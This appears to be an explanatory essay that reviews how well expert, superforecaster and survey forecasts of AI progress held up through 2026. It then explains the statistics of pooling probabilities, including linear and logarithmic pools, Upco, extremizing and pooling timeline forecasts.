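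In June 2026, LEAP reported revised forecasts of AI's importance in 2040 that raise the same problem. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. This closed about half the gap between the two groups. In the full survey, the superforecasters now gave a 34% chance that AI would be as important as electricity, almost the same as the experts.

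The superforecasters probably reacted to the same nine months of AI news as the experts, and they could also read the experts' earlier forecasts on the institute's website. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if they had reached this view from their knowledge of history and base rates alone. Individual revisions were far less uniform than one would guess from the averages. Among those who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

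### Mathematics and novels

The clearest error experts have shared so far concerns mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list, when it would routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and when it could solve a long-standing open problem without further human input. Respondents expected the bestseller 20 years before either mathematical milestone. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the forecasts as 22 years for the theorems and 27 years for the open problem, or about 2045 and 2050.

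The Washington Post reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and Fortune (2026) reported that the result was verified by the next morning. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. It reached the open-problem milestone about 24 years ahead of the forecast.

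A 50% chance by 2050 allows for an earlier date, so one early result doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, in a survey that had 1,580 respondents according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, which was 30 years away. The event happened less than two years after the survey.

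So many people probably made the same mistake because they had seen the same evidence. By October 2023, every respondent had seen chatbots write fluent prose and get simple sums wrong. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous, the average forecast for the bestseller moved earlier by about six years among respondents who were asked to name years. The forecast for publishable theorems didn't move, though the margin of error was about seven years either way. Grace and colleagues mention a report from April 2024 that still placed AI behind humans at competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

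LEAP's experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 of them in August and September 2025, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the September result is confirmed, that forecast was on the right side of 50%. But if the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 6% for the first year, when the result came. Todd, who is on the panel, had given 7% for December 2027 and calls that "woefully off".

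### The coding benchmark

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to predict the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

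The panelists disagreed a great deal, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, but the panel's median forecast was still far too low.

The error is a little less striking than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts were off by about three. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the leading models had each solved one problem when the survey ran, and three different problems between them. The question also asked for the best score of any model, so a lucky result could only raise the answer.

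Todd reviewed LEAP and other forecasts in October 2026 and found that the errors were almost all in the same direction, with AI advancing faster than predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

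The misses in this long list are correlated too. Faster progress in the underlying models raises scores in mathematics and coding and brings in revenue, so one mistaken belief about the pace of progress can make ten forecasts wrong. The formula for the effective number of experts also works for questions. If the errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, the ten questions together provide less evidence than two independent tests. It would be rash to conclude from this record that experts always underestimate AI and to move every forecast date earlier.

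### A group that was about right

Another group did much better over a similar period. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
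| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

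The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sums this up fairly as "about right on benchmarks", too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The benchmark errors went in both directions, so the group did not lean strongly towards slow or fast progress overall.

The forecasters still shared errors on single questions. With a few hundred answers, chance would move the median by only a point or two, but the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. On revenue, everyone received the same outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by about 3.4, which would have given roughly $22 billion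 from the correct starting point. So the outdated figure caused some of the error, and the group's shared underestimate of growth caused the rest.

The group also had help with its mathematics forecast. Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath, achieved before 2025 began, already beat the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher figures. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 275 had answered after the announcement, so most of the forecasts behind the accurate 40% came from people who had seen o3's result.

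These weren't typical AI researchers, either. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from it. A group that expects fast progress will look accurate in a year of fast progress, whether or not it has better judgment.

Forecasters who expected fast progress could also be wrong. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, described faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. Because LEAP's forecasts were too slow, averaging them with the scenario would have cancelled some of the error, and much more of it than adding LEAP panelists would have.

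The 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but we can't tell from that record which of them are right about HLMI, because those who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on the 2025 questions. The AI Futures Project calls it naive to conclude from the forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks that HLMI is on track for 2030, their median date.

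## Combine probabilities rather than count heads

Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 2%, 5% and 50%. The share of them who think it more likely than not is 0%. A reader who knows the three credences can pool them instead, but the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | How it works | Pooled probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 19% |
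| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Multiply the odds, take the cube root and convert back | 9% |

(The odds are 2/98, 5/95 and 1. Their product is about 0.00107 and its cube root about 0.102, which is a probability of 9%.)

The highest result is almost four times the lowest, although all three rules start from the same answers.

### What each rule assumes

The mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. Suppose one mycologist says there is a 50% chance that a mushroom is deadly, and another says one in a million. The geometric mean of the odds gives about one in 1,000, which some people might accept. But if one of the mycologists has misidentified the mushroom and you can't tell which, your risk is about 25%, too high to justify eating it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the mean, 5.5%, for someone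 who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust.

The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of the odds when each expert gives an all-things-considered view, partly because it beat the mean and the median in two large comparisons. It recommends the mean for models with incompatible assumptions. For example, one AI timeline might assume that today's methods will succeed, and another that engineers will have to emulate a brain.

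In practice, the rules differ mainly in how they treat very low answers. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts at 1% and 10% with a pair at 0.1% and 10%. The mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This greater sensitivity is an advantage if the expert at 0.1% has strong evidence, but a fault if he is merely overconfident. It is more likely to be a fault on extinction, where some respondents may write 1% and others 0.1% for the same vague sense of "very unlikely".

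The median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. The expert at 50% could move to 6% or 99% and the median would still be 5%. This protects the result from people who misread the question or write 50% when they have no idea, but it also discards a well-founded warning from a minority.

Another drawback of medians is that they may not add up to 100% when a question has several possible outcomes. If three experts each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the three medians add up to only 30%.

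### New evidence, split outcomes and zeros

Statisticians call a weighted mean of probabilities a *linear pool*. A *logarithmic pool* takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With two outcomes and equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Each pool has attractive properties that the other lacks. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the many rules statisticians had proposed by then.

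Suppose the three experts see evidence that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Their credences rise from 2%, 5% and 50% to about 17%, 34% and 91%, and the mean of the new credences is 47%. But a reader who averaged the original credences first, and then applied the same evidence to the resulting 19%, would get 70%. The logarithmic pool gives 51% in either order, because multiplying everyone's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten.

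Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this property *external Bayesianity*. Without it, someone who holds relevant information can change the group's answer by choosing when to release it. The mean can still be defended if exactly one expert is right. In that case, the new evidence also suggests which one, because the expert at 50% expected it more than the others did. A reader should then give her more weight, which produces the 70%.

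An advantage of the linear pool is that the probability it gives one outcome doesn't depend on how a pollster divides up the others. Suppose two experts both give disaster 10%. One gives 80% to a good outcome and 10% to a neutral one, and the other does the reverse. If the pollster asks only about disaster, both pools give 10%. If the pollster lists all three outcomes, the linear pool still gives disaster 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 15%, because the experts' disagreement lowers the pooled probability of the other two. This makes the logarithmic pool awkward to use on surveys like the one by AI Impacts, which asked respondents to divide 100% between five outcomes.

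In the early 1980s, János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have both of the following properties. The first is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. The second is that if the experts all agree on the probability of every outcome, the pool keeps those probabilities.

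A single zero also affects the pools very differently. If 99 experts give a disaster a 50% chance and one gives it 0%, the linear pool is 49.5% and the logarithmic pool is 0%. If another expert then answers 100%, the logarithmic pool is undefined. A reader could replace the 0% with 0.1% or 0.01%, but the result then depends partly on the number chosen.

No rule for combining probabilities has every attractive property. A rule that treats each event separately and preserves unanimous opinions has to be linear, but a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one expert gets all the weight. Genest similarly found that two intuitively appealing requirements together led to a rule that ignored every expert but one.

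### Why agreement on 70% need not mean 70%

If every expert says 70%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean all give 70%. That is sensible if the experts have all seen the same evidence and read it the same way. If they have seen different evidence, the group knows more than any one of them, and 70% is usually the wrong answer.

Suppose two experts start from the same prior odds *O*₀, and each then finds one piece of evidence. Her new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of her evidence, so a reader who knows her odds can work out the likelihood ratio:

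likelihood ratio of expert 1's evidence = *O*₁ / *O*₀

likelihood ratio of expert 2's evidence = *O*₂ / *O*₀

If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we fix whether the claim is true, someone who had both would multiply the prior odds by both ratios:

combined odds = *O*₀ × (*O*₁ / *O*₀) × (*O*₂ / *O*₀) = *O*₁ × *O*₂ / *O*₀

A credence of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33, and the square of that is about 5.44. What the two answers are worth together then depends on where the experts started:

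| What lies behind the two answers of 70% | Combined probability |
| --- | --- |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 50% | 84% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 90% | 38% |
| Identical evidence | 70% |

The probability is 38% even though both experts think the claim is probably true. Each expert began at 90% and found evidence that cut her odds by a factor of almost four, so a reader with both pieces of evidence has to cut the odds twice, from 9 to about 0.6.

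Dietrich and List make the same point about a panel of climate scientists who each give an event a 90% probability based on different private evidence. If their shared prior was much lower, the panel's probability should be above 90%. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when experts share all their information, and multiplicative pooling when their information is private apart from a common background. Most real groups fall between these cases. For example, two AI researchers have usually read the same papers, but each has also seen some experiments that the other hasn't.

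### Updating on a colleague's credence

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a similar rule for someone who learns what a colleague thinks. They call it Upco. If your credence is *p* and an equally reliable colleague with independent evidence has a credence of *q*, you should move to

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Upco is the two-expert formula with an even prior. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure that a dose is correct and then hears that a colleague has independently reached 96%. Averaging would lower her confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague agrees with her. Upco would raise it to just over 99.8%. If the colleague were only 50% sure, Upco would leave her confidence at 97%.

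Easwaran et al. offer Upco as a shortcut, because the full Bayesian method needs a probability for everything that a person's colleagues might say. With two claims and two colleagues who answer in multiples of 0.1, that means more than 300,000 possibilities. Upco gives the same answer as the full method if a colleague's odds equal the likelihood ratio of her report. For example, she must be four times as likely to report a credence of 0.8 if the claim is true as if it is false.

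Upco also gives the same result whatever order the opinions arrive in. Someone at 0.3 who meets a colleague at 0.5 and then one at 0.8, and averages her probability with theirs each time, ends at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.525. With Upco she ends at 0.63 either way. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) use the idea that order shouldn't matter to make a more general case for the rule. They conclude that if you are at 0.4 and a newspaper columnist is at 0.8, you should move to 0.73, not 0.6.

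Upco faces several objections, most of which Easwaran and colleagues raise themselves. One is that it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose your credence is 0.8 and two colleagues each have a credence of 0.6. Upco raises yours to 0.90. But if the colleagues have already compared notes and both moved to 0.69, applying Upco to their new credences raises yours to 0.95, although nobody has found new evidence. Giving each colleague a weight of one half brings it back to 0.90. If the partly dependent opinions of five colleagues are worth those of three independent ones, Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each of the five a weight of 3/5. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle such correlations in general.

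The rule's result also depends on how you divide the possibilities. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you that her credence is 0.5 in 8 April and 0.5 in 9 April. If you apply Upco only to the claim that it is 8 April, her 0.5 counts as no information and you stay at 1 in 365. You have to apply the rule to all 365 days at once to get the right answer, which is 0.5.

The most serious objection to using Upco for forecasts concerns events that are partly a matter of chance. Suppose two friends privately toss the same coin of unknown bias 20 times each, and each gets 15 heads. If all biases seemed equally likely at the start, each friend should give heads on the next toss a probability of 73%. Upco combines these into 88%, but the friends have seen 30 heads in 40 tosses between them, which supports only 74%. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but not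 given the result of the next toss, so the derivation of Upco doesn't apply.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that multiplication works for the friends' opinions about the coin's bias, but a slightly adjusted average is correct for the next toss. Easwaran and colleagues likewise advise applying Upco to hypotheses about the chance and then calculating the event's probability.

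Two experts who each give a 70% chance to an AI milestone by 2040 may be in the same position as the friends. If both think the technology is on course and the remaining 30% comes from wars or political decisions nobody can foresee, their agreement should barely raise a reader's estimate above 70%.

### Pushing the average away from one half

Forecasting researchers often *extremize* a pooled probability, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. The usual method is to raise the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

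new odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

With *a* = 2, a pooled 70% becomes 84%, the same result as multiplying the odds of two experts who have independent evidence and an even prior. In general, multiplying the odds of *n* such experts is the same as raising the geometric mean of their odds to the power *n*. If they all have identical evidence, the right power is 1. For a real group, the power should usually be between 1 and *n*, depending on how much evidence the experts share.

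Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any average that gives weight to at least two distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated and not sharp enough. For example, consider two calibrated forecasters with independent errors, who each say either 70% or 30% about events that occur half the time. When both say 70%, the average is 70%, but the event happens 84% of the time. When both say 30%, it happens only 16% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct.

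Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average of different forecasts doesn't match any information that one person could have, even if each forecast is a reasonable response to some information.

Baron and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 95%, a careless forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem. Second, forecasters give less extreme probabilities because each knows only part of what the group knows. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

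Extremizing has done well in practice, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved quickly. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that it improved averaged forecasts of international events. Satopää et al. (2014) averaged the logarithms of the odds and extremized the result, and on their geopolitical questions the best power was between about 1.2 and 3.9. Powers in that range would turn a pooled 70% into anything from 73% to 96%. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* acknowledges the good results but warns that letting the analyst choose the power makes it easy to fit past data too closely.

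One half is also often the wrong starting point. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue that a forecast is extreme if it is far from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a forecast of 40% is more extreme there than one of 30%, although it is closer to one half. If several forecasters with private evidence say 30%, the pooled forecast should probably be higher than 30%, but the usual method would make it lower. Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when experts share information that the reader lacks, the best pooled forecast can be less extreme than the average.

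For a rare event with no precedent, these problems can decide the answer. Here is what the credences of 2%, 5% and 50% imply if the three experts had independent evidence and a shared prior:

| Shared prior | Combined probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Extremizing away from one half with a power of 3 gives the 0.1% in the last row. But the first row is so high because an expert who started at 1% and is now at 50% must have found very strong evidence of danger. Nobody knows whether AI researchers share a prior about extinction, or what it would be, and there are no past extinctions from which to estimate the right power. The researchers also share much of their evidence, so the assumption of independence fails. For questions like this, it is safer to report both the mean and the median without extremizing.

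### Pooling timelines

People who summarise forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone often count the experts whose median date falls by a certain year. An expert's median date is the year by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance. If ten experts all name 2040, 100% of them have a median by 2040, but the pooled probability that the milestone will be reached by then is 50%. If they all name 2041 instead, the share with a median by 2040 falls to 0%, while the pooled probability for 2040 is just under 50%.

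The better method is to pool the probabilities for each year. AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues then proceed in three steps:

1. They fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. It gives a probability that the milestone will have arrived by any given year.
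2. For each year, they take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities.
3. They read off the years in which this average curve reaches 10%, 50% and so on.

In the 2023 survey, the average curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Three respondents whose curves were at 90%, 45% and 15% in 2047, for example, would have an average of 50% for that year.

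Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few people name years in the very distant future. In Adamczewski's tables, the median answer for the number of years until full automation of labor (FAOL) has a 50% chance was 70, and the mean was about 784,000.

The curves don't always fit. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't generally pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But replacing them with flexible curves that pass through every point barely changed the pooled result.

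The pooling rule matters more. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years, the mean answer was 12% and the median was 2%. A minority with high probabilities raised the mean. For distant dates the effect reverses, because a minority who expect FAOL to take centuries hold the mean down. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the average curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%. A pooled probability near 50% then describes almost nobody's opinion. (It also comes close to the case in which counting heads works, since most respondents are nearly certain one way or the other.)

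Adamczewski takes the median of the curves instead, with "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. The geometric mean of the odds was unusable because in almost any year many of the curves are so close to 0 or 1 that they determine the result. When Adamczewski experimented with raising every probability below about 10% to that level and lowering every probability above about 90% to that level, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean. So in the published forecast, a respondent who gives a 0.1% chance counts much the same as one who gives 10%.

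An average curve also tends to be too wide. Hora showed that combining experts' well-calibrated distributions with a linear rule, such as averaging, can only make the calibration worse. If every AI researcher were well calibrated, the average curve would rise too early and level off too late. But researchers whose answers shift by 17 years when the question format changes are probably not well calibrated, and many of their own curves may be too narrow. The average's extra width may offset this, so there is little reason to narrow it.

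### Should accurate experts count for more?

Giving more weight to more accurate experts can improve an average forecast. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, and one is typically off by twice as much as the other. The typical error of their equal-weight average is about 12% larger than the better forecaster's. If the better forecaster gets 80% of the weight, the average's typical error is about 11% smaller than hers.

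For AI, the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament justify giving domain experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on near-term questions.

Smaller differences in accuracy are much less useful. If one forecaster's squared error is on average twice the other's, the best weights are 2/3 for the more accurate forecaster and 1/3 for the other, but the typical error is only about 6% lower than with equal weights. If the reader mistakenly gives the larger weight to the less accurate forecaster, the typical error is about 15% higher than with equal weights. A short record can easily mislead a reader about who is better, and a record of ten questions is still short when one surprise in AI progress settles all ten.

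This helps explain why equal weights are hard to beat. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a literature review, concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Robert Winkler and Roy Poses wrote in 1993 that simple averages seem to do as well as or better than more complex methods.

Weights can also cause trouble with the arithmetic. Dietrich and List point out that if the weights in a linear pool differ between events, as they would if you gave a chip designer more weight on hardware and an economist more weight on jobs, the pooled probabilities may not add up properly. With Upco, giving a colleague a weight above 1 treats her as too cautious about her own evidence, when you may only have meant that she is a better judge than most. For example, if you are at 50% and give double weight to her 80%,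 you move to 94%.

A bigger problem is that questions with known answers are seldom the ones people care about. Even for timelines, past accuracy may not show whose forecasts deserve more weight. Weighting the AI Digest's forecasters by their 2025 scores would have left the group's date for HLMI almost unchanged, because those who expected it early had scored about as well as those who expected it late.
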